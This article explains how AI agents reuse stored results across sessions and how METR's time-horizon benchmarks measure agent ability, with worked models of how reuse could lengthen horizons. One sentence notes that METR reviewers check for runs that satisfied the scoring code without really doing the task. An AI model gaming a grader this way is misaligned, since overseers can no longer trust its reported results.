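# Measuring a model's ability to reuse earlier results across long tasks

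## What it means for a model to reuse an earlier result

In research on AI agents, reuse means that a system built on a language model applies something it produced in earlier work to a later problem. Such a stored result may be a function, a proved lemma, a note or a written procedure. People routinely do the same, as when an accountant reuses last year's spreadsheet or a mathematician cites a lemma she proved earlier. Tests of agents mostly don't measure reuse. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that interactive benchmarks score one task at a time in a fresh session. This omission matters for anyone who tracks AI progress by the time horizon (the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which an agent should succeed about half the time), because much long human work relies on what somebody made or learned before.

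An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model asks for an action, such as running a command or searching the web, sees the result, and chooses the next action. The software that runs the loop is called the scaffold. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post, uses the word "harness" for the part that calls the model and routes its tool calls to wherever they run.

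A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at one moment. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the far larger body of text the model learned from in training. The window is limited, and agents fill it quickly. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding and research agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session, and every call adds text. When the window fills up, the scaffold has to drop something or replace older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The window empties when the session ends, so "each new session begins with no memory of what came before," as an Anthropic post quoted by VentureBeat put it.

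Anything that should survive must therefore be kept in a persistent store. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a simple example, gives the model a directory where it can create, read, edit and delete files, and the files are still there in later sessions. The tool comes with a standing instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context window might disappear at any moment. Other stores hold skills, which are written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a later task. Using these stores does not change the model's weights.

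### A function for cleaning dates

Suppose a firm gives an agent the customer list of its Leeds office and asks the agent to sort it by joining date. The dates come in several formats: 03/04/2025, 3 Apr 25, 2025-04-03. The agent works out that this office writes the day first, writes a function that converts every date to the 2025-04-03 format, tests it and finishes the job. Over the following months, the agent gets nine more jobs with records such as invoices, deliveries and staff files, and each time the dates have the same mix of formats.

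An agent that reuses nothing solves this problem ten times, with ten chances to confuse days and months. An agent that kept the function could write it once and call it in the nine later jobs. (If the function has a bug, the bug also gets nine more outings.)

For that to happen, the agent must notice that the function is worth keeping, save it where a later session can reach it, find it when the problem comes back, apply it correctly, and replace it once it is out of date. Xue and colleagues give almost the same list for personal agents. Their benchmark takes agents through series of synthetic tasks, mostly office work, and wipes the context window between sessions. They also published traces of failures by an agent running MiniMax-M2.7 in Hermes, an open-source scaffold. They chose these traces to illustrate how a step can fail, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

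To decide whether a result is worth keeping, an agent has to guess what it will need later. It can't tell from the Leeds job that nine similar jobs will follow, and it may well discard the function with everything else in the session. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to know which pieces of text later turns will need. An agent can also keep the wrong things. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) drew random samples from the library of TroVE, a system that writes Python functions for mathematical word problems. One function only divides one number by another. Another is named as a test for cubes but checks whether $x^3 = x$, which is true only of −1, 0 and 1.

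A stored result can be correct and still be a poor thing to keep. The same study shows a lemma from LEGO-Prover, a system that turns informal proofs into machine-checked ones:

$$\prod_{k<n}\left(2^{2^k}+3^{2^k}\right) = 3^{2^n}-2^{2^n}$$

Few other problems will ever call for this product with exactly these two numbers. But the identity is a special case of

$$(a-b)\prod_{k<n}\left(a^{2^k}+b^{2^k}\right) = a^{2^n}-b^{2^n}$$

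which takes hardly more work to prove and would serve for any $a$ and $b$. The date function has the same weakness if the agent saves it with the column names of the Leeds file written into it.

An agent can do good work without saving it for reuse. In one of the traces from Xue and colleagues, the agent had met a procedure for sorting support tickets in an earlier session, but the lesson stayed in that session's transcript and never became a skill. In the later session, the agent was instructed to open the saved procedure and forbidden to invent one. Because there was no saved procedure, it produced no output. The date function would also be unavailable in later sessions if it were stored in a temporary folder that was deleted when the session ended.

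The agent also has to find the earlier result. In another trace, an earlier session had approved three of six items for reactivation, and the later task was to apply the same decision again. The session history contained the decision, but the agent listed the pending items, never searched the history, and left all six blocked. In the date example, the agent may write a new function without looking for an old one, or it may search for "timestamp" when the file is called "clean_dates".

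Mistakes in applying an earlier result are harder to notice. Suppose the sixth job comes from Chicago, where 03/04/2025 means the fourth of March. The Leeds function runs without an error and returns the third of April. A date such as 03/25/2025 would expose the mistake, since there is no twenty-fifth month, but the mistake can go unnoticed if every date in the file falls in the first twelve days of the month. Procedures can also be misapplied, and Xue and colleagues mark an agent down for doing the steps in the wrong order, skipping one or using the wrong tool.

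The last step is replacing a stored result that is out of date. Before the eighth job, the firm changes its house date format to 03-Apr-2025. The user tells the agent, which adjusts its code but doesn't update the stored file. The next session loads the old function and produces the old format. Xue and colleagues often saw this pattern in the Hermes traces, where the agent recorded the correction within the current session, but the following session read an older file and gave a stale answer.

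These steps do not matter equally, because the agent notices and saves a function once but has to find and apply it in every later job. Suppose an agent has nine later jobs that could use the function and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently, ignoring replacement. In 19% of cases ($1 - 0.9^2$), the function is never saved, and the agent has to start from scratch in all nine jobs. If it is saved, each later job has a 0.81 chance of a correct reuse. The average over all cases is therefore $0.81 \times 0.81 \times 9 \approx 5.9$ reuses out of a possible nine, so the agent loses about a third of the benefit despite its high success rate at each step.

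### How far a result has to travel

Within a single run, the agent may write the date function at its tenth tool call and use it again at its fortieth, on another sheet of the same file. The function is usually still in the context window, so saving and finding it take almost no effort. That changes when the run outgrows the window and compaction either removes the function or leaves only a summary that mentions it without the code.

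A project that takes many sessions needs a store of earlier results. Anthropic recommends that the first session write a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to the script that starts the project. Each later session reads these files before doing anything else and updates the log before it ends. The agent should tick off a feature only after testing it from end to end, because the next session will assume that ticked features work. The agent can notice fairly easily what is worth saving, because it knows that more work on the same project is coming and roughly what that work will need.

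The nine later date jobs are harder because they are different tasks, and nobody tells the agent that the delivery records resemble the customer list. During the Leeds task, the agent had to guess that the function would be useful elsewhere. Now it has to recognize that a new problem resembles an old file.

Evidence about one of these ranges does not apply to the others. An agent that keeps an excellent progress log may never build a useful library, and a high score on a test that leaves all earlier text in the context window does not show that the agent can store anything. Xue and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks that keep earlier content in view or let state persist across tasks. They clear the context between sessions, so a later session can benefit from an earlier one only through the store.

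### Use, reuse and adapted reuse

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues count a lemma as reused $n$ times if it appears in $n + 1$ proofs. By that rule, the function's run in the Leeds job is a use but not a reuse, and running it in ten jobs counts as nine reuses. The distinction matters because an agent could write a helper function for each problem, store it, call it once and never use it again. Its library would grow and every solution would call a library function, but no solution would draw on work from an earlier problem. The agent would only have spent extra computation on each one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues don't count this as library learning, a term they reserve for building up functions, tools or lemmas that serve many problems. They found that a system with published gains hardly ever reused what it had stored.

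Reuse can be direct or soft. In direct reuse, the agent calls the date function unchanged. In soft reuse, it copies the function and swaps day and month to suit Chicago. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compare this to forking a code repository, which means copying somebody's project as the starting point for a new one. Soft reuse probably saves less work, since the agent still has to read, edit and test the code, but it handles differences that would make a direct call fail. It is also harder to observe. A direct call leaves the function's name in the new code, whereas an edited copy can be mistaken for new work, and vice versa, because any two competent date functions look similar.

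### Why prompt caching is something else

Model providers also use the word "reuse" for prompt caching, where it has a different meaning. When a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each piece of text, called key-value tensors, which it uses to process later text. An agent sends the same long opening, with its instructions and tool descriptions, at every turn. The provider can store the tensors for that opening and skip recomputing them whenever a new request begins with exactly the same text. A changing timestamp at the top of the instructions is enough to prevent a match, and the stored tensors expire after five minutes to 24 hours.

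Lumer and colleagues ran web-research agents with 10,000-token instructions on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and caching at its best setting cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Caching saves the provider from processing the same text again. The model ends up with the same numbers it would have computed anyway, so caching adds nothing to what the agent can do. In the second date job, an agent with caching but no store still writes the function again, though its prompt costs less. Since caching and reuse can each lower the cost per job, anyone who treats a falling cost as a sign of reuse should hold caching fixed.

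### Where the idea comes from

Systems that build their own libraries of reusable functions predate language-model agents. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by searching for short programs. After each round, the system looks for fragments that its solutions share and adds them to its library as functions that later programs and library functions can call. It also trains a neural network to guide the search. For lists of numbers, it built about 20 routines, each on top of earlier ones, and could then sort a list in five calls. Written with only the starting functions, the same program takes 32 calls, and finding it by brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years. On 108 text-editing problems, the share solved within ten minutes rose from 3.7% before learning to 79.6% after it. This gain is the combined effect of the library and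 the network.

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a skill library to an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Each skill was a program, which the agent stored with a description once a separate GPT-4 instance had confirmed that it did its task. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five closest matches. The agent was then tested on four unfamiliar tasks, three runs each, in a new world with an empty inventory. It succeeded in all 12 runs with the library and in 11 without it, but the average number of prompting rounds was 18 to 21 with the library, depending on the task, and 26 to 36 without it. On these tasks, the library mainly reduced the amount of prompting needed and hardly expanded what the agent could do.

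## What time-horizon tests measure and what they leave out

The time horizon expresses what AI agents can do in terms of human working time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Whether an agent's reuse of its own results can affect its time horizon depends on how it is measured.

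### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A program scores each result.

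METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the same tasks as the agents, using the same instructions and tools. They earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of only the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate, as is common among the longest tasks. When METR released its 228-task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and biased.

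METR next runs the agent six independent times on each task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models. (Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs.) In each run, the agent starts in the task's environment and works until it submits an answer or hits a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also check for runs that satisfied the scoring code without really doing the task.

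METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026) models the chance $p$ that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and looks for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit each agent's record. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and $p$ is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR writes only "log", but the formula it gives for the horizon at any other success rate,

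$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

follows from the curve only if the logarithm is the natural one, to base $e$. Another base would rescale $\beta$ and leave $h$ where it is.

For example, if an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives it an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes.

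The 12 hours is how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% is the success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original suite. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

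### The values, and the 16-hour warning

In METR's January 2026 estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 3 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting, and correcting it lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put its horizon at roughly 16 hours. With that result, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

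METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks on both sides of it, including hard ones that the agent fails, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Near the edge of the suite, the estimate also depends oddly on results on easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was better than the real one. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit failures on easy tasks.

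Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

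All the horizons above come from METR's earlier suites. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). That round added open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

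### What counts as one task

METR uses "long task" to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split up. A typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already failed. By contrast, METR counts solving a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of the agent) could each take one problem.

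Reuse makes this distinction harder to draw. Suppose a person needs an hour for the first of the ten date-cleaning jobs described earlier, and 20 minutes for each of the other nine because the function already exists. One person can do all ten in four hours. Ten people working in parallel need ten hours of labor in total, since each has to write the function. The jobs can be split up, but doing so loses the six hours saved by reuse. Under METR's definition they still seem to be ten separate tasks, and a baseliner who came to any of them without the function would take the full hour.

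### Does the procedure miss reuse?

Nothing an agent makes in one run is available in the next, even when the tasks are similar. METR groups similar tasks into families, and in one family in the 2025 suite the agent has to make crosswords of different sizes, such as 3×3 in one task and 5×5 in another. A person who had written a program for the small grid would reuse it for the large one, but an agent has to start over each time. Over six runs of each of these two tasks, it may write much the same program twelve times.

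METR has a good statistical reason for this. The curve assumes that the chance of success depends only on the agent and the length of the task. If the runs shared a persistent store, success would also depend on which tasks the agent had already done. Two laboratories that ran the same tasks in different orders could then get different horizons for the same agent.

The tasks also leave little to reuse. Kwa and colleagues explain that the suites isolate a specific unit of work, so the tasks usually need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. Lee notes that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to looking only at jobs of a day or two when a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. Two agents that perform equally well within a single run would get the same time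 horizon, even if one kept an excellent library of what it made and the other deleted everything at the end of each job.

Long tasks already require reuse within the run. An agent that forgets which fixes it has tried will not get through several hours of debugging. Some old evidence suggests that improvement in this ability contributed to longer time horizons. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that repeating unsuccessful actions accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, against 2 of 32 by o1, a model from 2024. So the time horizon does reflect some kinds of reuse. But a single run, however long, doesn't test the guessing and recognizing that made the nine later date jobs hard.

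A long enough task might close even this gap. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of working time as a milestone partly because new employees finish onboarding and start to be useful around then. An agent with a one-month horizon could perhaps learn how an organization works, as a new employee does. This is a conjecture about future agents, since the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

Another reply is that the human baseliners are also new to each project. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours, and it says that somebody who already knew the project would probably need less time. This answers the objection that the comparison is unfair to the agent, because neither side has earlier work on the project to draw on. It doesn't show whether an agent would be faster on its twentieth job in the same code base than on its first,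 as a person would. Testing that requires a benchmark that scores a sequence of related tasks.

### Insiders and newcomers on the same issues

Time-horizon tests compare models with people who are also new to the work. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared newcomers with insiders on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues and had outside contractors try them too. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would any proposed change to the code. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, which made six items in total, and the paper reports contractor times for four of them.

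| Item | Maintainer | Contractor | Slowdown | Extra minutes | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16× | 76 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5× | 93 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14× | 64 | 1 (on a slight variant) |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6× | 88 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long, but that ratio may not hold for longer work. On each issue, the contractors needed about 65 to 95 minutes more than the maintainers, as one would expect if most of the difference were time spent learning the code base. Another issue took a maintainer 235 minutes, and there is no contractor time for it. If learning the code base still added about 80 minutes, a contractor would have needed only about a third longer than the maintainer.

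Four items are too few to settle which description is right. Three of them took the maintainer only five minutes, so any fixed amount of extra time produces a large ratio. On issue 8, the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes, so the real slowdown was larger than 5.5x. Besides their experience with the project, the maintainers may also have had more of the general knowledge that people can have without ever seeing the repository. Contractors asked what DVC was, a tool the code base relies on, and had to remind themselves what bootstrapping means in statistics.

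The paper also defines context more broadly than stored results. Context includes memories of past bugs in the same package and fluency with the code, both of which come from earlier work on the project, but it also includes knowledge of what the organization cares about. The slowdown therefore roughly measures insiders' advantage over outsiders, and only part of that advantage comes from reusing earlier results.

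METR gave the same issues to agents built on three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. Issue 11, which required adding simple comments to ten Python files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no agent completed it in about 30 runs. The agents had knowledge of the tools that had puzzled the contractors, but they had difficulty with the larger context of a real code base.

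These results support METR's claim that the horizon describes low-context work. They also support the critics, because being an insider helped a great deal on these issues, and agents never get the chance to become insiders under the time-horizon procedure.

The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real issues in large open-source projects, are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code base, so they leave out the time needed to learn it. Kwa and colleagues had their own baseliners do six of the tasks. Four had an estimated fix time under 15 minutes and took the baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, against a nominal 4 minutes for that group. The other two had an estimated fix time of one to four hours and took the baseliners an average of 132 minutes, against a nominal 120.

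This sample is also tiny, but it shows the same pattern as METR's own issues. Leaving out the start-up time makes a short task look far shorter than it is for a newcomer, but hardly changes a long one. This can distort a trend as well as individual values, because weaker models succeed mainly at easy tasks, whose lengths the estimates understate most. Their horizons therefore come out too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had 39 and 51 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates may explain the faster trend.

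An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor is less of a problem for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reanalysis couldn't test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners, a bias that might change the doubling time.

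An engineer who stays with a project learns the code base once and then works faster on every later issue. A newcomer's time on an issue includes all of that learning, while the SWE-bench Verified estimates exclude it. An agent that starts fresh in every run has to learn the code base again for each issue, whether or not the benchmark's human times include this learning. The scores don't measure how much of it an agent could avoid on a second issue by keeping notes from the first.

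The human slowdown doesn't predict this saving either, because information that helps people can mislead an agent. In a separate experiment, METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the report's name from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the report's name, it searched more broadly and found the right document more often.

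### Gaps that stored results would not close

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a note with METR in January 2026 about how people misread the time horizon. He stressed that the measurement is imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. He also listed ways in which the tasks differ from real work. They need little context, have well-defined goals and are less messy, and an agent does them alone, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. Horizons also vary by field, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

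Of these, only the lack of context is directly about reuse. An agent with perfect access to everything it had done would know its code base, but it could still misread a screen or fail at a job where nobody has defined success. Collaboration is harder to separate from reuse, since a record of past conversations would surely help. But METR had no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a person, so Kwa could not say whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback during the work.

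Kwa and colleagues tried to measure messiness by rating the longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the environment changes on its own and whether one mistake can do permanent damage. The average task had 3.2 of these factors and none had more than 8, while they estimated that "write a good research paper" would have between 9 and 15. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Two of the factors are close to reuse: whether the agent has to modify itself or build a tool for itself, and whether it has to improve itself permanently across a wide range of tasks. But both describe what a single task demands, not whether the agent can use anything from an earlier task, so adjusting a horizon for messiness doesn't account for missing reuse.

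The same confusion can arise with data from real workplaces. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's chart suggests, and he attributes the gap to messiness. Messiness may well explain most of it. But measuring task length by how long an insider would take, rather than a newcomer as METR does, will also give the same agent a shorter horizon, even on tidy work. A test of how much reuse contributes would have to vary reuse and messiness separately.

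METR's newer tests fill some of these gaps. The November 2026 update tested judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Another METR project has agents build on earlier work. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started six models from one of the later records, with up to $10,000 per run, to find the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved genuine improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The agents started from almost two years of other people's work, but they had no earlier results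 of their own to build on.

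## How much reuse could lengthen a time horizon

Time-horizon results can't show how much longer an agent's horizon would be if the agent could reuse its earlier work. One can estimate this roughly by adding stored results to a model of how success falls as tasks get longer.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such model. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Failure then works like radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. If an agent has horizon $h$, its chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

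$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6.25% of 16-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

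The model fits a task that is a chain of subtasks, all of which have to succeed. One 60-minute subtask carries the same risk as six 10-minute subtasks, so it doesn't matter how the task is divided. But the model doesn't account for an agent that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers.

Ord's curve also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord thought his curve fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he had not yet formally compared them.

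### Adding stored results

The extension that follows is an illustration made for this text, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that stored results cover a fraction $r$ of the work in a task, so the agent has to do only $(1-r)t$ of it afresh. Suppose also that the reuse itself goes right with probability $q$. That includes finding the stored result, applying it correctly and noticing if it is out of date. If the reuse and the fresh work succeed or fail independently, the agent's chance of success is

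$$S_{\text{reuse}}(t) = q \cdot 2^{-(1-r)t/h}$$

The new horizon $h'$ is the task length at which this equals one half. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

$$\log_2 q - \frac{(1-r)\,h'}{h} = -1$$

and therefore

$$h' = \frac{h\,(1+\log_2 q)}{1-r}$$

If an agent has a 4-hour horizon and its stored results cover half of the work, its horizon doubles to 8 hours when reuse always goes right ($q = 1$). The horizon is about 5.4 hours at $q = 0.8$ and about 3.9 hours at $q = 0.7$, which is slightly shorter than without a store.

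Reuse shortens the horizon whenever $q$ is below $2^{-r}$, which is about 0.71 when $r$ is one half. This threshold has a simple meaning. In a four-hour task, the stored results replace two hours of work, and an agent with a four-hour horizon has a 71% chance of doing two hours of work correctly from scratch. So the store helps only if the agent is more likely to reuse the old result correctly than to redo the work correctly. (The horizon ignores cost. An agent might still save its owner money by reusing results at $q = 0.7$.)

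The same store can help with long tasks and hurt with short ones. At $q = 0.7$, the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks falls from 84% to 64%, because the agent already completes most of them without the store, and the store adds a new way to fail. Its success rate on 16-hour tasks rises from about 6% to 17.5%. The 50% horizon hardly moves, even though success rates on shorter and longer tasks change substantially.

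Unreliable reuse lowers the horizon more when the required success rate is higher. Without the store, the agent's 80% horizon is about 1.3 hours. With reuse that works 80% of the time, the 50% horizon rises to 5.4 hours, but the 80% horizon drops to zero because the agent fails a fifth of even the shortest tasks. To lengthen the horizon at success rate $p$, $q$ must exceed $p^r$, which is about 0.89 for the 80% horizon with $r = 0.5$.

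In the formula, $q$ is the same for tasks of every length, but a long task may need many stored results. If it needs ten and the model reuses each one correctly 95% of the time, it will reuse all ten correctly only 60% of the time. This would put $q$ below the threshold of 0.71 even though each reuse looks reliable.

It also treats $r$ as the same for every length, and that is probably wrong for some kinds of reuse. In the date-cleaning jobs described earlier, the function saves 40 minutes of a one-hour job, so $r$ is about two thirds, and perhaps it would still be two thirds for a larger job of the same sort. But on METR's own repository, insiders saved about 80 minutes over newcomers on each issue, whether the issue took them 5 minutes or 20. If stored results save a fixed time $c$ instead of a fraction, the same derivation gives

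$$h' = h\,(1+\log_2 q) + c$$

For the agent with a four-hour horizon, saving 80 minutes lengthens the horizon to 5.3 hours if reuse is perfect and leaves it at about 4 hours if $q$ is 0.8. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the same saving adds only 11%, even if reuse is perfect. Notes about how a code base works may therefore matter less to the horizon as agents improve, while a library that saves half of every job remains as useful.

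All these horizons, like METR's, count the working time of a person who has no stored results. If the human baseliners received the same store and it saved them the same fraction, each task would count as shorter. The agent's horizon would then be $h(1+\log_2 q)$, which cannot exceed $h$. So reuse lengthens the horizon only when the agent has an advantage that the baseliners lacked.

### Failure rates that fall as a task goes on

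Ord no longer thinks that the failure rate is constant. He changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for risks that change over time. With $h$ as the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's original model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI system he tested, and the best systems were between 0.6 and 0.9. For humans, $k$ was about 0.37.

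In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every system. He relied on this result rather than on the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He takes a $k$ of about 0.6 as typical for agents. At that value, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 74% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 84% and 6% under a constant hazard rate. A human with the same horizon and a $k$ of 0.37 would succeed at 66% and 31% of those tasks.

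How much reuse helps depends on why the failure rate falls. Ord suggested in his first paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Each task could then have its own constant failure rate, and the average would still appear to fall because the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones. In that case, if stored results cover half of a task, it behaves like a task half as long. But agents may instead go wrong mostly at the start of a run, for example by misunderstanding the task. Stored results that replace the first half would then remove much more than half of the risk.

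The table gives the new 50% horizon in each case for an agent that starts at four hours and has half of its work covered.

| Chance that reuse goes right | Constant failure rate | Falling rate ($k = 0.6$), task behaves like one half as long | Falling rate ($k = 0.6$), store replaces the opening half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 0.8 | 5.4 hours | 4.2 hours | 12.6 hours |
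| 0.7 | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours |

The middle case is worse than the constant rate whenever reuse is imperfect, and the store doesn't help until $q$ reaches 0.79. The last column is far more favorable, with up to a sixfold increase. We can't tell from METR's data which column is right, because they record how long a task takes people and whether the agent passed, but not when in the run it went wrong. Hamilton adds that longer tasks in the data are also generally harder, so nobody can separate the effects of time and difficulty.

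It is also unclear whether the Weibull curve fits better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that it fitted seven language models better and seven worse. The two curves nearly agree around the 50% point but diverge at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A more human-like $k$ would have explained this perfectly, but the model's estimated $k$ was much like that of other agents.

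*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation of why long tasks are hard. A longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to contain a very hard one, and whether the agent succeeds depends on the hardest. Suppose that the task draws a number of random difficulties proportional to its length, that the agent draws a number of random abilities, and that the highest draw wins. The agent's chance of success is then

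$$S(t) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

If stored results cover a random half of the subtasks, the horizon in the running example is 8 hours at $q = 1$, 4.8 hours at $q = 0.8$ and 3.2 hours at $q = 0.7$. But in practice an agent mostly stores what it has already managed to do, which is unlikely to include a subtask it would otherwise fail. If the store covers only easy subtasks, the agent must still solve the hardest one, so its horizon doesn't change, though it may finish sooner. This would fit the Voyager tests described earlier, where the skill library mainly saved prompting.

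The essay itself points out that a constant failure rate ignores recovery from small errors, while the hardest-subtask model ignores failures on easy subtasks. Ord replied that he saw the constant rate as a first approximation and a null hypothesis that he expected somebody to improve on. He suggested modelling a task as a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, all of which the agent has to pass. This is probably the most realistic of these models for estimating the effect of reuse, but it would also need data on which subtasks the stored results cover.

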